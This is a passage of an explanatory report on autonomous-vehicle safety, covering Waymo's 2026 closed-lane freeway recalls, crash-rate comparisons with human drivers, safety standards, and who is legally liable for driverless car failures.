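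Simulation makes thousands of runs affordable. It can estimate how often the car fails in a given situation, but not how often the situation occurs:

failures per mile = Σ (occurrences of the situation per mile) × P(failure in that situation)

Suppose the car enters the closed lane in 1% of simulated closures. If it meets such a closure every 50,000 miles, it will make the mistake once in 5 million miles, or once in 500,000 if it meets one every 5,000 miles. Simulation cannot show how often the car will meet these closures on real roads. The accuracy of the 1% figure also depends on how realistic the simulated cones are.

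In February 2026, Waymo adopted the Waymo World Model, a simulator built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's model for generating scenes that a user can move through. The simulator generates lidar data as well as images. Engineers can change what the car does, rearrange the road and the traffic, or use text to set conditions such as the weather. They can turn dashcam or phone video into a simulation. Waymo has used it to simulate snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, tornadoes and an elephant.

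A simulator like this could ease one problem in NVIDIA's tests, where the images became unreliable once the car strayed 4 metres from its recorded path. A generated scene can, in principle, follow the car anywhere. Its accuracy is harder to check, because few lidar recordings of events such as tornadoes exist for comparison. Engineers also still have to think of a rare case, such as meeting an elephant, before they can simulate it. Waymo had been using the model for about two months when its cars began driving into freeway roadworks, a much more common hazard. The model may still be useful, since it may have prevented other failures that never became public.

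### Standards for hazards nobody has listed

Two standards address this problem directly. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that is working as its developers designed it, with no broken part. It sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Change the design or restrict where the car drives | Check that it stays this way |
| Unknown | Search for these with analysis, simulation and road tests | Harmless unless conditions change |

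A developer tries to find unknown hazardous scenarios and then fix them so that they are no longer hazardous. The standard also requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Each developer sets and justifies its own target, so two companies can follow the standard and reach different levels of safety. Because nobody can count unknown scenarios, a developer has to estimate how many are left, using a method such as Good–Turing.

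UL 4600, which Koopman helped write, requires a safety case, meaning a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. It has long lists of hazards to consider, and developers are expected to keep looking for others. Developers must also track safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show if a claim in the argument were false.

A developer might claim that its cars enter a closed freeway lane less than once in a million freeway miles. If the fleet exceeds that rate, the claim is false and the developer has to revise its safety argument, even if nobody has been hurt. This is better than waiting for crashes, but it works only if the company measures closed-lane entries and sets a demanding limit.

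### The freeway closures

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes is a good test of whether developers can fix rare cases, because the company knew about the problem and had several chances to solve it. The industry long assumed that freeways would be easy because they have no jaywalkers or unprotected left turns, according to a Verge article quoted in Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026). Waymo (2024) offered its employees driverless freeway trips in Phoenix after structured tests, simulation and driving on public roads. It opened freeway trips to paying passengers in November 2025. A year later, Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

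The entries up to June in this timeline come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The later counts come from accounts of the second recall, 26E086, by Rivers and by Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks |
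| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it can find and address the causes |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software on its cars; the recall covers 3,871 |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more events in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo takes a step to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes |
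| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, of 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo had already tried to fix the problem in April, after the Phoenix events, by restricting freeway driving until it had improved how its cars noticed and responded to closures. The Bay Area cars then failed in a different way, driving through gaps in a line of cones without having passed a closed ramp. Waymo said the cars had given too much priority to other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

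The June update was broader. According to NHTSA, it improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. This last change is the kind most likely to generalise, because the software doesn't have to identify the cones with certainty before the car slows down. Waymo also improved its information about planned roadworks and let remote workers do more for a car that had entered a construction zone.

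Freeway service came back gradually. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return in late July. The published accounts of the second recall mention no closed-lane events between the June update and 1 October, so the repair may have looked successful for about three months. But if the cars drove few freeway miles in that time, the lack of reported events is only weak evidence that the repair worked.

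### Did the repair work at all?

The June filing lists 13 events in 38 days, and the November filing lists 11 in 40 days. The similar totals are some evidence that the update achieved little, but they aren't conclusive. Waymo may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn, after adding Austin, and it had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. The June filing also refers to "other events" that it doesn't list.

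If the cars passed the same number of closures in both periods, counts this small would be consistent with anything from a 60% fall in the rate to a 90% rise. Even that range is too narrow, because the events came in clusters. Five of the six in Phoenix happened on one day, all seven in the Bay Area happened on one day, and three happened on 9 November.

Waymo's cars were still driving into lanes marked with cones nearly six months after the company had identified the problem, so the fix evidently did not cover every arrangement of cones. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* relays Koopman's explanation from The Verge. He thinks Waymo has struggled with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since it moved to end-to-end AI, which learns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. Such a system can go wrong when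 something familiar appears in an unusual setting.

Koopman's theory fits the cones well and would explain why fixing one closure didn't fix the next, but it is an outsider's theory. Waymo left the cause field blank in its June filing, and its remark about the priority of other hazards suggests that the error was at least partly in planning. Only Waymo can compare the old and new software on the same closures, which could test Koopman's theory.

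The 6 November repair was different. Wilkins calls it a software update, while Clubic says it changed where the cars were allowed to drive. If Clubic is right, the cars had not become better at recognising closures and depended on Waymo to keep them away. Three days later, three of them entered closed lanes. The weather restrictions after the San Antonio flood had the same weakness.

(The dates are not entirely clear. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, puts the three-car incident near Burlingame that the California DMV cited on 5 November, four days before the three entries in the recall. These may be separate incidents.)

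Waymo says that none of the 11 closed-lane events in the second recall caused a collision or injury, but 11 events are too few to be very reassuring. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the collision rate is 3/11, or 27%, and an exact calculation gives 24%. Even if one entry in five led to a collision, a rate that would rightly alarm road crews, Waymo could still have had 11 entries without one.

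According to CBS News, the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" and said the incidents had continued despite the corrections after May. It also cited the traffic break on Interstate 280. The DMV will keep the ban until Waymo provides evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. Waymo has since stopped driverless freeway trips across the US, though it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy.

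Closures are common enough to test directly, unlike most rare cases. If the DMV wanted 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures it passes, Waymo would have to pass about 3,000 in a row without a mistake. Fifty test cars that each passed five closures a night would make 3,000 passes in 12 nights, but if they passed the same five every night, they would test only five arrangements of cones. Passing 3,000 different closures would take much longer but give far better evidence that the fix generalises.

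Waymo's cars also kept passing stopped school buses after the fix. In both cases Waymo had a description of the fault, recordings of it and time to test the fix, which is more than it will have for a case no car has encountered.

### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo's overall crash record is much better than these recalls suggest. Sataua writes that Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance, more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

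Such a comparison sets the number of crashes involving Waymo's cars against the number expected of human drivers over the same distance on similar roads. The roads must be similar because crash rates in a quiet suburb and a city centre are very different. Minor crashes are also hard to compare, since many human drivers never report theirs. Serious crashes are harder to overlook, but there are fewer of them to count.

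A 95% reduction is unlikely to be the result of small numbers alone. If human drivers would have had 80 serious crashes over that distance (an invented figure), Waymo would have had 4. The margin of error on 4 crashes is wide, but the true reduction would still probably be between 87% and 99%. However, 270 million miles is too short a distance to compare deaths reliably, because American traffic kills only a little over one person per 100 million miles.

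Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised a better objection with Sataua. Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of the 270 million miles were driven by versions that may differ from today's. The trend seems to favour Waymo. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew. But a falling average can't rule out a bad release, and miles driven before a release provide little evidence about any new faults in it.

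An average can also hide a dangerous kind of road. Suppose freeways made up 5% of the miles, and that Waymo had 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers on ordinary streets but only 50% fewer on freeways. The overall figure would be

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 50% = 7.25% of the human rate, or about 93% fewer.

In this example, Waymo's rate relative to human drivers is ten times as high on freeways as on streets, but the headline figure changes by only two percentage points. If Waymo were no better than human drivers on freeways, the headline figure would still be 90%.

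Closed-lane entries that end without a collision don't appear in crash statistics. The 95% and the "imminent hazard" can therefore both be accurate, because the 95% covers injuries that have happened and the "imminent hazard" concerns injuries the DMV expects if the entries continue. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, sometimes drunk or looking at a phone, but the DMV's statement, as CBS News reports it, includes no human rate for comparison and no rate per mile for Waymo. Waymo could supply its own rate by publishing its freeway mileage and the number of closures its cars passed correctly.

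Reimer thinks a growing fleet has to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers. At road closures, there is a practical reason to want more than a good average. If one Waymo drives into a closure, the next may do the same, just as a second car in Phoenix hit the same towed pickup as the first.

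## Who is legally answerable for each choice?

A person who drives into a closed lane can expect a ticket, and a lawsuit if they hit a road worker. When a driverless car makes the same mistake, there is no driver at the scene to blame, so the police and the injured worker have to look for a company, or for someone who made a decision about the software months earlier. Who is answerable depends partly on what the car did.

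| What the car did | Who is most exposed | Usual legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kept going and hit something | The developer or fleet operator; at Level 2, the driver and sometimes the carmaker | Negligence, product liability |
| Braked for nothing | Often the driver behind, then the developer | Negligence, safety recall |
| Stopped and blocked the road | The fleet operator | Permit conditions, traffic law |
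| Handed over too late | The person in the seat or the carmaker, depending on the country | Criminal law, product liability |

### Hitting something the car had detected

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. In a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand described it with a formula. A defendant is careless if they leave out a precaution for which

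*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. This is nearly the same calculation as the braking threshold. On the dark road, with a collision 100 times as bad as a needless hard stop, slowing down was worth its cost and braking hard was not. By Hand's formula, a driver who didn't even slow down there would be careless. Juries rarely see such a sum, and usually just decide what a reasonably careful person would have done.

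Software can't owe anyone a duty of care, so a claimant has to show that the people who designed, tested or operated it were careless. That takes experts and access to the company's files. Koopman and the law professor William Widen have proposed treating the manufacturer as the driver instead. The company would pay if a human who drove the same way would have been negligent, and nobody would have to examine the code. This would make ordinary cases much cheaper to bring. But under a human standard, the company wouldn't be liable when its car failed to act on evidence that no human could have had, such as a radar echo from beyond the reach of the headlights.

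Product liability is about the product's condition instead of anyone's carelessness. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out two tests for a defective design, and Florida lets claimants use either:

- Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended or foreseeable use.
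- Under the risk-utility test, the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without it.

Suppose a car detects a mattress in its lane, can't classify it and drives into it. An ordinary buyer would surely expect the car to avoid a large solid object, classified or not, so the first test favours the claimant. The test gives less guidance on the dark road, because ordinary buyers have no expectations about how software should weigh one doubtful echo against an empty camera image.

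The risk-utility test suits that case better, since the claimant has to name an alternative design and the defendant can point to its drawbacks. Braking hard for every lone echo is a poor alternative if it causes 550 needless stops for each collision prevented. Slowing down to check is much better. In the Tempe crash, a claimant could have proposed keeping an object's tracking history when its label changes, as Uber's software later did. Neither test requires a manufacturer to build the safest possible design, as the Florida court points out.

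A product can also be defective because of an inadequate warning. This matters mainly at Levels 2 and 3, where there is a driver to warn. A notice that the car may misjudge unfamiliar objects is useless to a pedestrian and of little use to a robotaxi passenger. On the car's screen, Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but didn't mention the risk of injury or death if they failed to. The Florida court treated those messages as instructions, which don't satisfy the duty to warn.

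### Benavides v. Tesla

That order comes from the most important American case so far on a car that detected an obstacle and didn't stop for it. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

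The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian. It gave no audible alert and didn't apply the emergency brakes. Autopilot switched itself off and showed a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the crash. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, and the two sides disagreed about whether that disabled the automatic braking.

In August 2025, jurors found Tesla 33% responsible, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* puts Tesla's share of the compensation at $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, with another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement. McGee had already settled.

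In letting the claim reach the jury, the judge, Beth Bloom, relied on evidence that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and that the design made them complacent. McGee thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. The claimants' engineering expert never firmly concluded that the automatic braking should have triggered, and the verdict was not a ruling that a car must brake for whatever it detects.

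Tesla mainly argues that McGee was the sole cause. He admitted that driving safely was his job and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet if he had looked up. The court replied that an injury can have more than one substantial cause. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, a jury had earlier cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the person suing was a driver who had been drinking. Benavides and Angulo, by contrast, were standing beside a parked car and had never agreed to rely on Autopilot.

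Tesla (2025) also argued that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation awarded against the company. Using Tesla's figure of $42.3 million for that compensation, the cap would reduce punitive damages from $200 million to about $127 million. Bloom upheld the whole verdict in February 2026. In September, the injured side asked the appeals court to leave it in place (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla was still urging the court to vacate it on 9 November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*), so the verdict could still be overturned.

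Tesla's best argument is that the driver, McGee, was to blame. Whatever happens on appeal, a company that runs driverless cars has no driver to blame and will have to defend the car's decision.

### Does a log of conflicting sensors count as notice?

Punitive damages require more than a mistake. In Florida, a claimant needs clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, meaning a conscious disregard for other people's safety. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what the company knew beforehand.

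In Benavides, Judge Bloom pointed out that the NTSB had recommended limiting systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for, and that there was evidence Tesla could have done this. Tesla had also recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention by McGee in three months. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court had refused punitive damages in another Autopilot case, Tesla v. Banner. It called the system "state-of-the-art" and found no evidence that Tesla knew it was likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Bloom distinguished Banner partly because there was such evidence in Benavides.

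The reasoning in both rulings suggests that a single logged sensor disagreement would prove little, though neither ruling concerns such a log. With the figures used earlier, radar and a clear camera contradict each other on about 1% of empty stretches of road, so a large fleet would record millions of these conflicts, nearly all of them harmless. If radar echoes with no matching camera image keep coming from one hill, and an engineer has written a report about it, the company would struggle to deny that it knew. In an ordinary negligence claim, it may be enough that a careful company *would have* noticed. A fleet operator that already searches its recordings for hard braking would find it awkward to explain why it never searched for repeated sensor conflicts.

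Earlier crashes can also serve as notice, but only if they are similar enough. Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) describes a central pretrial dispute over whether jurors could hear about other Autopilot incidents. Tesla later complained that the court had admitted evidence of dissimilar accidents. This argument is especially useful to a defendant in a corner case, because almost any strange object differs from the last one. A sensible test would be whether one fix would have covered both incidents, which is also the test engineers need for counting kinds of case.

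Treating logs as notice gives a company a reason to keep fewer of them, because they can be used against it, and a camera-only car never records a conflict with radar in the first place. American evidence rules address a similar problem by generally not allowing later repairs to be used as proof of a defect, so that companies aren't afraid to make them, but logs have no such protection. The better answer is to make the records compulsory, but current rules don't require enough. Under UN Regulation 157, a Level 3 car has to record when the system was on and when it issued a takeover request. Those records help establish who was driving, but not whether the radar had detected something the camera missed.

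### Braking for nothing

Many American states presume that a driver who runs into the car in front was careless. This helps a company whose robotaxi is hit from behind after stopping for a shadow, but the other driver can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the stop was sudden and unjustified. A jury can then divide the blame. If a motorcyclist who hit the robotaxi has $100,000 of losses and the jury finds him 40% responsible, the company would pay $60,000 in most states.

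Germany's road traffic regulations are more direct and forbid the driver in front from braking hard without a compelling reason. German courts have often ruled that a small animal is not a compelling reason. Braking hard for an unidentified object therefore carries a legal risk if the object turns out to be a cat, even if a child was a real possibility at the time. It would be fairer to judge the braking by the evidence available when the car braked.

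These rules can distort the threshold a company sets for braking. Failing to brake for a pedestrian can lead to a verdict in the hundreds of millions. Much of the harm from a needless stop falls on the following driver's insurer, or on passengers who are annoyed but don't sue. C_f is therefore lower for the company than the full harm of a false alarm, and the software that costs the company least brakes too often.

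US recall law partly corrects this, because nobody has to sue. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a defect posing an unreasonable risk to safety must report it within five working days and repair them for free, whether or not it was careless. Cruise's 2024 recall over hard braking is an example. NHTSA can also investigate early. According to the Los Angeles Times, it began investigating Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car launched in Austin.

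### Stopping in the way

A lawsuit is a poor remedy for delays caused by a blocked road. During the San Francisco power cut, a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. A patient suing over that delay would have had to prove that an earlier arrival would have changed the outcome. A shopkeeper who lost an evening's trade would probably get nothing, since courts usually don't compensate purely financial losses of this kind. A claim is simpler if somebody runs into the stopped car. In Germany the keeper, normally the owner or operator, is liable without fault for injuries from a vehicle in operation, and German courts count a car stopped in traffic as still in operation.

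Regulators have more influence here. A traffic ticket normally goes to a driver, so police in California could do little about a driverless car. Since July 2026 they have been able to give the manufacturer a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance, which it must pass on to the DMV. The DMV can use the record of these notices when it reviews a permit, but the notices aren't fines. The same legislation lets emergency officials mark off an area, and the company then has two minutes to instruct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The deadline applies only to the instruction, so a car stuck in traffic may take longer to leave.

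Cruise's penalties show how differently the law can treat a bad manoeuvre and a bad report about it. NHTSA found that two of the company's reports on the October 2023 crash left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise had to pay $1.5 million and amended four reports, according to the NHTSA consent order. It then agreed to pay another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of providing a false record to influence the investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Under this deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors hold back the charge for three years while the company keeps to its terms (Claims Journal, 2024).

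None of that $2 million was for the decision to move off again. A false report is much easier to prove than a bad driving decision, because nobody has to establish what a careful machine would have done. Penalties for false reports are still worthwhile, since regulators can't judge the driving if the company hides what happened. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also makes it a crime to withhold or falsify safety information, with heavier penalties if someone then dies or is seriously injured.

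### Handing over too late

The only person convicted over the Tempe crash was Rafaela Vasquez, the operator who should have taken over. Prosecutors first charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). The felony could be reduced to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

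Uber was not charged. Polk (2019), a county attorney who took the case because the local office had worked with Uber, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons. She also thought the video of the collision probably did not show the events accurately, and recommended that an expert analyze what the operator would or should have been able to see that night. Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

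That outcome is uncomfortable because Uber chose the one-second delay, switched off Volvo's emergency braking and supervised its operators badly. Criminal law is easier to apply to a single inattentive person than to a series of design decisions made by many employees. But Vasquez was paid to watch the road and wasn't watching it. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* calls the car Level 3 and asks whether anyone could reasonably have been expected to respond instantly. That would be a strong defence for the owner of a Level 3 car who was reading when the takeover request came, but it is weaker for a test operator, whose job was to supervise an unfinished system.

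German and British law both give the Level 3 user limited legal protection. Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, the driver may turn away from the traffic but must take over without delay when the car issues a takeover request, or when it is obvious from the circumstances that the car can no longer drive as intended. Because of the second condition, a driver can be at fault even if the car never issues a request.

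The British Act gives the "user-in-charge" immunity from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The immunity normally lasts until the end of a transition period that follows a takeover request. If the car issues the request 5 seconds before it reaches a wreck and the period is 10 seconds, the person is still immune when the crash happens. A 2018 Act makes the insurer pay for accidents that an automated car causes while driving itself, so victims don't have to wait until fault is settled. The insurer can then pursue the manufacturer.

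Some American states have tried a simpler rule. Florida, for example, treats the automated driving system as the operator while it is on. This protects the person in the seat, but software can't pay a fine, so a company must still be legally answerable for it.

### Comparing the rules

| Law | Who answers | Main test | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Safety Act | Manufacturer | Unreasonable risk to safety | Recall and free repair |
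| California permits | Permit holder | Safe operation on public roads | Restriction or loss of the permit |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The company behind the system, and a licensed operator if no user is in charge | Safety at least equal to careful and competent human drivers | Fines, or loss of authorisation |
| German Road Traffic Act | Keeper, without fault | Injury or damage from the vehicle's operation | Compensation, up to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident |
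| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer | The safety people are entitled to expect | Compensation without an overall cap |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Manufacturer seeking approval | A structured safety argument | Refusal or withdrawal of approval |

"Careful and competent" is a higher standard than the average driver meets, because the average includes people who are drunk or asleep. The British Act also requires ministers to frame their safety principles so that automated cars make the roads safer overall. The standard doesn't settle hard cases such as the dark road, where a careful and competent human would see only asphalt. A car with radar could meet the standard there without using its better evidence. The Act depends on detailed regulations, and the government has been aiming to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

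The EU directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A court can presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use. Driving into a mattress in daylight might well count as an obvious malfunction, but ignoring one doubtful echo at night probably wouldn't. A claimant who faces excessive technical difficulty in proving a defect can still get a presumption by showing that a defect is likely.

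Manufacturers can defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, except in countries that opt out of this defence. Even in a corner case, another company's published recall could defeat the defence, because the test is what anyone could have discovered. If the manufacturer keeps updating the software, the relevant period continues after the sale. An update that substantially changes an older car may also bring that car under the new rules.

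German law also requires a driverless car that can't avoid all harm to give human life the highest priority, without weighing people by personal characteristics. To follow this rule, the software needs some estimate of which objects are people, and in a corner case it may have none.

The UN regulation adopted in June 2026 will not determine who pays after a crash. It will probably take effect in early 2027, because regulations under the treaty it falls under normally do so about six months after the UN notifies member countries, unless more than a fifth of them object. The United States isn't a party to that treaty and lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so an American developer won't need approval under the regulation at home.

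### Breaking a traffic rule to get past an obstacle

A driver can often legally cross the centre line to pass a fallen tree. Florida's traffic law lets drivers go left of the centre when an obstruction makes it necessary, provided that they give way to oncoming traffic. British drivers may cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle or a cyclist going no faster than 10 mph, or because of circumstances outside their control. An automated car can use the stationary-vehicle exception only if its software identifies the object as a vehicle and rules out, say, the back of a queue that is about to move. The exception for circumstances outside the driver's control covers a mattress, but the software would need to determine when circumstances are bad enough.

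Police orders can also make an otherwise illegal manoeuvre lawful, as at the Woodside fire, where the officers wanted drivers to go the wrong way. Without such an order, a court may still excuse someone who broke a rule to avoid a greater harm. This works for people because judges can look at the emergency afterwards, but a developer has to decide in advance whether every car should break the rule. Tesla made such a decision when it let a test version of FSD roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. Many human drivers do this, but in 2022 Tesla had to recall nearly 54,000 cars to remove the feature.

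Germany requires the car to stop first and ask its technical supervisor. This works well for a broken-down lorry on a quiet street, since a person judges the exception and there is a record of who approved it, but it is too slow when the car has two seconds to swerve over a solid line. For those cases, a regulator could publish a short list of permitted exceptions that depend on measurable facts, such as an empty oncoming lane and an object too large to drive over, so that the car would need to know the object's size but wouldn't have to identify it.

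To qualify as self-driving under British law, a car must have an "acceptably low" risk of committing traffic infractions, not zero risk. The Act doesn't set a numerical limit for that risk.

### One decision or the fleet's record?

A company with a good safety record can reasonably object to being judged by its worst incidents. If driverless cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, large verdicts over rare failures could delay them and lead to more deaths. Business groups have made a related argument in Tesla's appeal, saying that the verdict could stifle innovative products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of claimants' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

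Compensation should depend on the single decision, not the driver's overall record. Twenty careful years don't excuse a human driver who runs over a pedestrian, and they don't reduce the pedestrian's medical bills. Paying every victim needn't ruin a safer company. If Waymo's claim of 82% fewer injury crashes is right, its cars have 18 such crashes where human drivers would have 100, so it could pay about 5.6 times as much per crash before its total bill exceeded theirs. Punitive damages could use up that margin, since Tesla's total damages in Benavides were about 5.7 times its share of the compensation, but courts reserve them for companies that knew of a danger and ignored it.

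Advertising a fleet's safety record can also count against a company in court. Tesla published reports claiming that its cars were far safer on Autopilot, and the judge cited them among the reasons an ordinary buyer might not realise that relying on the system was dangerous.

A decision about whether cars may operate at all should depend on data from many trips, but the totals have to be broken down. Land Line reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 by 19 November. That count is almost meaningless without the mileage, because Waymo runs by far the largest fleet. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) notes that California acted despite Waymo's claimed 95% reduction in serious crashes. That claim shouldn't have stopped it, since an average over all roads can hide trouble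 at closed lanes. The DMV had already tried a narrower restriction, according to CBS News. It then closed the freeways to driverless Waymos but let them keep carrying passengers on ordinary streets, where their record is good.
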